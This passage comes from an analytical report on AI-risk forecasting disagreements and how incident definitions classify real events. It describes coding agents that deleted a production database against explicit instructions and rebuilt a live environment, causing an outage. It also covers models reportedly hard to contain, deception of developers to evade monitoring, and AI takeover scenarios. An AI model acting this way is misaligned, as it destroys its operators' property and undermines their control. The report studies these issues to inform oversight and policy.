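The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio fell from 250 to about 167. At the end, every sceptic still gave a lower forecast than every concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

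Forecasters could also read the same definition differently. One sceptic began at 0.1%, focusing on the words "million years". They later raised the forecast, partly because they noticed that the definition also covered a disaster that wiped out much of the population before 2100 and led to extinction a century later. The same sceptic cut the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that output below $1 trillion would mean at least 85% of people had died.

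### Changing the outcome and the period

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes. Their broadest question covered whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points | 167 |
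| More than 60% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 points | 32 |
| At least one of the broader set of harms | By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 points | 4.6 |
| At least one of the broader set of harms | Over 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

When asked about the chance of 60% of people dying rather than the chance of existential catastrophe, the two groups gave answers that were closer in ratio but further apart in percentage points. They also disagreed about what would happen to the survivors. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe was about an eighth of their median for 60% of people dying, while the concerned group's was about five-eighths. These fractions are rough, because different people may have supplied each median and a slow collapse could meet one definition without meeting the other, but they fit the arguments each side gave. Sceptics said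 that killing everyone is very hard, since people live in so many places and conditions. A concerned participant replied that an AI system willing to kill 60% of humanity would probably not care about the rest, and would want their energy and materials. This disagreement is about what AI would do, not about how "existential catastrophe" is defined.

The two groups came closest on the broader set of harms over 1,000 years. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told 80,000 Hours that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about when it will become dangerous. The table's final row can't confirm this by itself, because it differs from the first row in both outcome and period. Comparing only those two rows doesn't show whether the wider range of harms or the extra nine centuries narrowed the gap.

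The third row helps to separate the effect of the outcome from that of the period, because it changes the outcome and keeps the date at 2100. Broadening the outcome cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6, and lengthening the period then cuts it to 1.3, so the broader outcome closed most of the gap by this measure. In percentage points, however, broadening the outcome widened the gap from 19.9 to 27.4, and only the longer period narrowed it. Changing the period first might give a different split, but checking this would require each group's forecast for existential catastrophe alone over the full 1,000 years.

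The forecasts for separate periods support Karger's point about timing. The concerned group gave the broader harms a 35% chance before 2100, 3% between 2100 and 2200, and 1% between 2200 and 3023. The sceptics' figures rose from 7.6% to 12% and then 20%. (The sceptics' figures add up to 39.6%, more than their 30% for the whole period, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the total.)

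The two groups can give similar totals and still expect different outcomes. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave about 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance that people would misuse AI and cause a large fall in well-being, at 4% compared with the concerned group's 2%.

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Karger acknowledged that the groups might picture different levels of ability when they read that description. Sceptics argued that the remaining tasks could be important, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use the technology widely.

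The researchers asked both groups in what year AI would have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". It is hard to say how much of this 405-year gap comes from different expectations of AI's progress, because the question could also cover people who freely follow AI systems' advice, and it is unclear whether it covers people who gradually merge with AI systems. The researchers accept that the wording was highly imperfect.

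### What would change their minds

The project mainly aimed to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change what people believed about the larger risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out the forecast if it didn't happen, because a consistent person's two possible future forecasts must average out to the present one. If U is existential catastrophe and C is the event in question:

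P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

The formula limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%.

The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether the evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment.

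Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants they call Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR reported these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts to get a 22% chance of such a report. Given that chance, the gap would shrink by only about one point on average.

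The median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance that METR would report these abilities by 2030, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it did. The expected agreement therefore comes mostly from the case in which METR doesn't report them and concerned people become less worried.

Other questions would drive the groups further apart. Participants considered whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried. Each group would treat a change of mind among people whose reasoning it already trusted as a sign of important new evidence.

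AI's success at hard intellectual tasks mattered much less to either side. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. OpenAI's AI agents solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By the participants' own forecasts, this should barely affect the dispute, since the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% after such a success and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%.

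The cruxes also raised problems of definition. Participants considered what it would mean for AI risk if world output rose at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. Ten thought this would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no difference. Stella, a concerned participant, pointed out that the rules excluded output from AI that humans didn't control. Stella therefore took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and would put the risk at 1%. Vincent, also concerned, took it as a sign of how powerful AI had become, and would put the risk at 60%.

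Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" A worried person might imagine an AI that defeats a government's efforts to turn it off, while a sceptic might imagine a trivial case that only technically meets the criteria. They could then seem to disagree about what the event would show, even if they would react to the same event in the same way. The researchers think better wording would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

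The conditional forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes considering two escalating AI disasters before 2030, their median forecast if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a slightly clarified version, it was 17%. The researchers warn that many of the cruxes' rankings could change with different participants, since each group had only 11 members. These participants didn't expect any one of the questions they considered to settle the dispute, but the project did not rule out that evidence before 2030 could settle it.

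### Different starting points

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

The groups reasoned differently about unfamiliar events. Many sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed predictions of disaster often fail. Many concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent being to be similarly dangerous to people. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

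Teshi, a concerned participant, explained how this could produce such different numbers. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. To use invented figures, if four things must go wrong and each has a 20% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If four things must go right and each has a 90% chance, humanity has about a 66% chance of survival, and the risk is 34%. Neither calculation depends on what "catastrophe" means. Choosing between them requires knowing which list describes the problem better, and the two sides disagreed about what kind of evidence could show that.

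The groups' values seem to have differed much less. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried, and one called a 1% risk high. Another said that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die the same way they would respond to a 25% chance.

### Takeovers that the definition leaves out

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the institute's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from an AI takeover. He sees no reason why a takeover would usually shrink the economy or reduce the population to under a million. AI systems in charge might expand the economy enormously and leave some people alive. He described five scenarios that he would call existential catastrophes but that don't meet the definition. The table also compares these scenarios with two of the project's other questions.

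| Greenblatt's scenario | Existential catastrophe as the institute defined it | More than 60% of people die within five years | AI displaces humans as the primary force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions, and leave survivors a tiny share of resources | No | Only if about 5 billion die | Yes |
| AI systems ally with a powerful country and gradually take control without mass killing | No | No | Yes |
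| AI systems gain legal rights and peacefully acquire most wealth and power | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems keep people alive for their own purposes and mistreat them | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems kill all but a few hundred thousand people, freeze some of them, and later give humanity a moderate share of resources | No | Yes, if it happens quickly | Yes |

Greenblatt accepts that people might disagree about how bad the second and third scenarios are, because everyone alive could still have a full and comfortable life. He counts them because humanity would lose control of nearly all the resources it might one day have used. His judgement, like Ord's definition, is based on humanity's long-term potential.

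The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Ord's. They interviewed experts but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. The researchers also noted that a large gap remained on the question about 60% of people dying.

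That question addresses only part of the objection, because it covers the fifth scenario and the deadliest versions of the first but none of the peaceful takeovers. The researchers also argued that the definition captured much of the risk that the concerned participants saw, since they gave it such high probabilities. But a high probability of extinction or collapse doesn't show how much additional probability a person would give to takeovers that people survive. Greenblatt noticed that the concerned group seemed to expect far more deaths than he did, so his estimate of a quarter may not apply to them.

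Greenblatt suggested testing for a takeover by asking whether the AI systems in charge would be able to kill or torture people easily. He agreed that the criteria would also have to exclude AI systems that people had deliberately chosen as successors and would still be happy with afterwards. This test would be much harder to apply than a count of survivors, because it depends on what powerful systems could do and on how people would later feel about their choice.

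The same belief can therefore produce very different numbers under different definitions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover that permanently deprives humanity of most of its potential, and that a quarter of such takeovers would end in extinction or collapse. The forecaster would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 40% under Ord's definition and 10% under the institute's. Someone who saw only the two numbers might think the forecaster had become much more optimistic.

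During the project, one concerned participant lowered a forecast from 65% to 55% after deciding there was about a 10% chance of AI taking over without causing extinction. Under a definition that included takeovers, the forecast might have stayed at 65%. The six concerned participants lowered their forecasts by 55 percentage points in total, and this change accounted for 10 of those points, so part of the apparent convergence may have come from the definition.

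A broader definition could have either narrowed or widened the gap between the groups. Many sceptics expected AI to gain great power eventually, so they might have given peaceful takeovers a much higher probability than extinction. But they expected this to take centuries, so a deadline of 2100 would still have kept their forecasts low.

### Tools and agents

People may also disagree because they picture different kinds of AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field invited 1,090 people to take a survey, and 111 AI experts, mostly academics, responded. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, but did not define catastrophic risk. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements.

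Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, and others overstated catastrophic risks. Those in the second tended to see AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

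Many people held views from both clusters. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a risk can deserve attention and still be smaller than others claim. But without a definition, readers cannot tell whether these respondents had the same disaster in mind each time.

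Individual comments suggest that respondents did picture different dangers. When Field asked for the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI instead of slow damage to society, such as rising inequality and the spread of fake news. Another named the belief that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans. A third complained that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible.

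Field also found that less worried experts tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

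Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with this research more than from disagreement with it, but the correlations don't establish this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so concern could lead to familiarity. A third factor could also produce both. For example, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people who join such a programme are likely to be both worried and well read. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

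The relationship was also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that others overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

An experiment within the survey gives slightly better evidence about cause and effect. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages to read, three about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the effects were not statistically significant. A few minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a field, and because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, Field could easily have missed a small effect. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the views of the institute's sceptics. They read recommended material on AI risk, questioned specialists and argued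 with concerned researchers for weeks, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points.

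## Deciding whether a real event counts

People who disagree about the future of AI also disagree about past events. To classify an event, someone has to establish what harm it did and what part AI played, and then choose a definition. Two people who agree on the harm and AI's part in it can still classify the event differently if they choose different definitions.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

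The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary for AI incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions, which experts and officials deliberated over for more than 18 months, according to the OECD article *Name it to tame it*.

The OECD paper "Defining AI incidents and related terms" separates harm that has occurred from harm that might. An "AI incident" is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss counts as a hazard.

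An incident is "serious" if someone dies or the harm is of comparable weight. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This definition sets no minimum death toll, so whether an event counts as a disaster depends on where it happens. If a faulty AI system poisoned a remote village's only well and killed three people, the event could be a disaster. If another killed 60 people in Tokyo, the city might cope easily, and the event would be only a serious incident, even though it would pass California's threshold of 50 deaths.

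DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in terms similar to the OECD's. One death is enough to qualify, but disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. The EU definition also requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system, while the OECD's covers harm from using a system even when it works properly.

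Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, an AI system directly causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. It indirectly causes a harm if, for example, it misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on that reading gives the wrong treatment. Harm from a use that nobody could reasonably have foreseen doesn't count.

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The company is therefore the first to judge whether its own product caused the harm. The EU has postponed its main rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It is therefore unclear how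 many companies have to report before then.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the EU's Code that deals with serious incidents, they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that training produces) out of secure storage.

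California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, turns into actual harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply if the model did so in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

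The act therefore sets different thresholds for events that it calls by the same name. A broken wrist counts if loss of control caused it, but a chemical attack that a model helped to plan counts only if it harms more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer has to decide what it means before deciding whether to report the injury.

The public will see few of these reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that European reports go to several authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. A recent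 amendment will send some of them to the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Outsiders mostly have to rely on databases that volunteers, researchers and the OECD build from news reports.

### What the public databases include

The editors of the AI Incident Database, one of the best known databases of its kind, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves AI and affects people, property or the environment (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The words "alleged" and "near" make this definition broader than the OECD's. For example, the database includes Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the OECD would class as a hazard if nobody was hurt.

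The editors often struggle to decide where an incident begins and ends. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of the families lost their children to foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm stopped, and an editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Incidents are even harder to define when the harm is to society. YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, which may have damaged public debate even if no individual viewer was a victim.

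Paeth and colleagues also think some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable. Saying that AI caused a harm requires a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Compulsory reporting would only partly help, because a company may not have kept the relevant logs.

These choices greatly affect the totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three databases and finds 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds come only from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories about both incidents and hazards. The researchers therefore first had to check whether each record involved actual harm and a contribution from AI.

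One database entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users. Three of the 12 entries reported safety tests in which testers deliberately prompted the harmful replies. The researchers also estimated that chatbot use had grown faster than the harm, so a typical conversation may have become safer even though the total harm increased.

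### How often coders agree

If a definition is clear, different people should apply it to the same event in the same way. Few studies of AI incidents have tested this, and the tests are small. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a way of classifying AI security incidents, and three of its researchers separately tagged five incidents. They measured agreement by dividing the number of tags they shared by the total number they used. The average was 0.71, where 1 means identical tags. They disagreed most about how to classify the harm, and attributed this to two of the three having less background in the subject. When ChatGPT did the tagging, its agreement with the researchers was only about 0.55.

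*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports a larger test, on 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. The researchers measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed, where alpha fell below the conventional standard of 0.80. The coders then settled every disagreement by discussion, so each incident has a single label in the final data, but an outside coder might choose a different one.

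Some researchers handle doubtful cases in other ways. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records about AI agents, flags cases where the AI's causal role is debatable, but reports no agreement statistics. For *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), one person extracted the facts of each incident, and a second extraction was then done without reference to the first. Where the two differed, the researchers tightened their coding rules.

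All these tests used events that someone had already accepted as AI incidents. Deciding which events to accept is probably harder. Coders who share a rulebook are also likely to agree more often than a company's lawyers and its critics would. Even with careful rules and repeated revision, Paeth and colleagues found that they could reduce variation between coders but not remove it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the task.

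### Four events, seven definitions

The table applies seven definitions to a coding agent that deleted a company's database, a strike on a school in Iran, a week of technology outages, and unreleased models that companies reportedly found hard to contain. "Unknown" means the verdict depends on facts the companies have not published.

| Definition | Deleted database (2025) | Minab school (2026) | Outages (November 2026) | Unreleased models (November 2026) |
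|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Yes | Yes, since an allegation is enough | Only outages that someone blames on AI | Perhaps, as a near harm |
| OECD: AI incident | Yes | If AI contributed | Perhaps one of them | No reported harm, but perhaps a hazard |
| OECD: AI disaster | No | Perhaps, if AI contributed | No | No |
| EU: serious incident | Perhaps, as serious harm to property | No, because the law exempts military AI | No | Unknown |
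| SB 53: critical safety incident | No | Probably not | No | Unknown |
| EU Code: loss of control | Yes, according to Apollo | No evidence of it | No evidence of it | Unknown |
| Safety Report 2026: loss of control | No | No evidence of it | No evidence of it | Probably not |

### The deleted database

The facts of the 2025 case are largely undisputed. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database, the live data its service ran on, despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The people in charge then easily regained control.

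Stix and colleagues at Apollo argue that this event fits the EU Code's definition of loss of control because nobody could reliably direct the agent. It doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition, because people regained control so easily, and it doesn't fit the 2026 edition's wording either.

Even under the Code, readers could disagree about whether the loss of one company's database counts. It fits the Code's definition of loss of control. But like the unwanted egg purchase, it could hardly have had the market impact that the Code requires of a systemic risk, so a reader who considers the whole document may say that people didn't lose control.

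This dispute is almost entirely about wording. If both sides stopped using the phrase "loss of control", they could agree that the agent disobeyed a clear instruction, destroyed valuable data and was easy to stop. They might still disagree about what the case means for the future. A worried researcher could see the disobedience as a small example of something that would be disastrous in a more capable system. A sceptic could reply that the company had let software delete live data without anyone's approval, and that the remedy is ordinary access control. Both could be right, and Stix and colleagues themselves recommend giving AI systems only the permissions a task requires.

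A similar case from December 2025 is harder to classify. Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues, who describe the case, say the system was working as designed and the agent broke no explicit instruction. If so, whether the case counts under the Code depends on whether "reliably direct" covers expectations that people leave unstated. Most people would say a plumber who demolished the house was out of control, even though few would think to tell a plumber not to.

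### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, more than twice California's threshold.

The dispute is about AI's part in the deaths. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November 2026, cites US officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June interview that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role,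 if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

EU law doesn't apply to military AI, but the European Commission's "but for" test still shows why the question is difficult. If old records listed the school as a military site, human planners working from the same records might have chosen it too, and the children would have died even without AI. But planners without AI might never have prepared 1,000 strikes in a day, and with fewer targets they might have had time to notice the mistake. The answer depends on whether one compares the actual campaign with the same campaign without AI or with the slower one that people would have fought instead. An investigation could establish what the software recommended and who checked it, but not which comparison is right.

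The death toll alone doesn't make the strike a catastrophe under SB 53, because the model must also have done one of the things on the act's list. Maven wasn't used for a chemical or nuclear attack, and there is no public evidence that the model evaded anyone's control. The strike could still count if the model's conduct would have been murder had a human done it, and no human meaningfully supervised it. If an officer approved the strike, it probably doesn't count on this ground, though someone could argue that a person who approves targets every few minutes isn't meaningfully supervising.

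SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A mistaken attack isn't automatically unlawful, but if a court found that the strike was, only this exclusion would stop applying. The strike would still have to match something on the list, and the model would still have to be large enough to count as a frontier model.

The OECD's definition is much easier to meet. It covers harm that the use of AI leads to indirectly, so an officer's approval would not rule the strike out. If AI did contribute, the strike might qualify as an AI disaster, because the death of 120 children could overwhelm a local community. The AI Incident Database requires only an allegation, so its editors could list the strike before anyone had established the cause.

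The strike probably wasn't a loss of control as the EU or the Safety Report defines it, since nothing suggests that people couldn't direct the software or switch it off. It would count under the broader definition that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues propose, because commanders meant to hit only military targets and failed to do so.

Values affect this dispute too. Someone who calls the strike an AI catastrophe may want to hold software companies responsible, while someone who rejects the label may worry that it excuses the officers who approved the target. The two could agree about every step that led to the strike. Their argument would be a metalinguistic negotiation about who should be blamed, so the Pentagon's findings would not settle it.

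### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* The timing still led many people to wonder about AI, but Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI.

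The disagreement in this case is mostly about facts. A person who believes that AI caused the outages and a person who accepts the official account disagree about what happened, and logs and technical investigations could help resolve that in a way a shared definition would not. If investigators found that one faulty update caused several of the outages, it would make sense to treat those outages as one incident and add up the damage. Without a common cause, the week's total would combine damage from unrelated incidents.

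The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching, meaning the installation of software fixes. Organisations have been racing to fix security flaws that AI has found, and a hurried fix can cause a fault. AI may have caused the outage under the "but for" test, because without it people might not have found the flaws so soon. If so, the OECD's definition could include the outage, since the use of AI would have indirectly led to a disruption of what many would call critical infrastructure.

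The EU's definition would probably exclude the NSA's outage even if it had happened in Europe. An AI system that correctly finds a flaw has not malfunctioned, and a disruption that ends within days is not irreversible. A practical objection to counting the outage is that if nobody had fixed the flaws, attackers might have exploited them and caused a worse one. Mengesha and colleagues recommend subtracting the harm AI prevents from the harm it causes, and by that measure AI might have done the NSA more good than harm that week.

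### Models that outsiders can't examine

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others say that training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back.

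"Hard to contain" could describe very different events. A model might have broken out of its test environment and reached the internet, or tried to and failed. It might have ignored instructions and caused only a short delay. To apply any of the definitions, an outsider would need to know what the model did, whether the testers had set out to provoke it, how long they took to stop it and whether anyone suffered harm.

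Each missing fact matters to a different definition. If the testers could not reliably direct a model, the case may fit the EU Code's wording. It probably doesn't fit the Safety Report's, because the companies apparently still control the models well enough to keep testing them. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report that a model deceived it in a test designed to elicit deception. It might have to report the same deception if it happened during ordinary work inside the company and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The report would be confidential, so the public might learn only that the state had received one.

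Bollinger and colleagues describe this as a general problem for people who monitor AI from outside, because the companies hold much of the most telling information, such as a model's internal logs. The researchers knew of no confirmed loss of control as of June 2026, but that is weak evidence about models that outsiders have never been able to examine.

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to say whether the companies have lost control. But when employees who have seen the same test results disagree about whether training should stop, they probably disagree about what future models will do or how much risk is acceptable.

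### Warning shots

Many researchers hope that before AI causes a catastrophe, it will produce a "warning shot", a failure that does limited harm but persuades people to act. This requires people to recognise the failure as a warning. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, people will both miss early warnings and "cry wolf" over trivial failures.

One solution is to set the categories before an event happens. The Institute for Security and Technology has defined five levels of severity, which its researchers discuss in *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026). They want policymakers to know when to pause and intervene. The move from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people could, in theory, still reverse what is happening. At level 4, the AI system may be concealing its actions and may already have done real harm.

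Reversibility is a sensible boundary, but it is hard to judge during an emergency. The deleted database belongs at level 3 or below because people quickly regained control, but during the first few minutes the company might not have known that they would. Officials who wait until they are sure a situation is irreversible will have waited too long, so they have to act on a probability.

There is also no general agreement about what the levels measure. IST describes loss of control as gradual, so a model that misleads its operators is already at an early stage of it. Gruetzemacher deliberately limits the term to scenarios that could become catastrophic or worse, and notes that other researchers define it more broadly. IST and Gruetzemacher could therefore both consider an event an important warning but disagree about whether it counts as loss of control.

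People who agree that an event counts may still respond to it differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would have stayed far below the concerned group's even if models were found to be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. A monitoring team might receive 1,000 reports a year, of which one is a sign of serious danger. If its test never misses a real danger but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless reports, it will raise about 50 false alarms and one true one. Each alarm then has about a 2% chance of being real.

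The usefulness of such a test depends on how people respond to an alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that a response would prevent and C is the cost of responding. If p is about 2% and L is $1 billion, each alarm justifies spending up to about $20 million. That would pay for an investigation or a brief shutdown of one system, but not for closing a region's data centres. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers and argues that introducing them now would be relatively easy politically. Because people could reset them quickly, they might also make false alarms less expensive. However, the calculation leaves out lost trust, and after 50 false alarms from one team, people may ignore its next warning.

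People can also change their criteria after an event to fit what they predicted. Someone who predicted disaster may call an ordinary software fault a warning shot, while someone who predicted safety may call a real warning a bug. IST's researchers say that worrying behaviour is already appearing in products people use, and that others often dismiss it as "glitches".

A boundary can be moved for honest reasons. Saeri and colleagues raised the money threshold in their Delphi study because a threshold that real events have already passed can't be used to distinguish between experts' forecasts. As a result, $50 billion of damage is catastrophic on the draft scale but not on the final one. Anyone who revises a definition can avoid confusion by classifying past events under both versions.

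A narrow, written question makes it harder to change what counts as an event. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a standard form for such questions, which asks how many harmful events of a stated kind occur in each period among a group with a given exposure. For example, one could ask how many times a year coding agents with access to live databases delete data against an explicit instruction. The 2025 case would count whether or not anyone called it a loss of control, and researchers could compare the number of deletions with the number of agents in use.

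Narrow questions can miss new kinds of harm, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method will not identify such harms. A list of possible warning shots written in 2023 would probably have included an AI system that attacked an intelligence agency's computers, but it might well have left out one that found so many real flaws that the agency's own repairs caused an outage.
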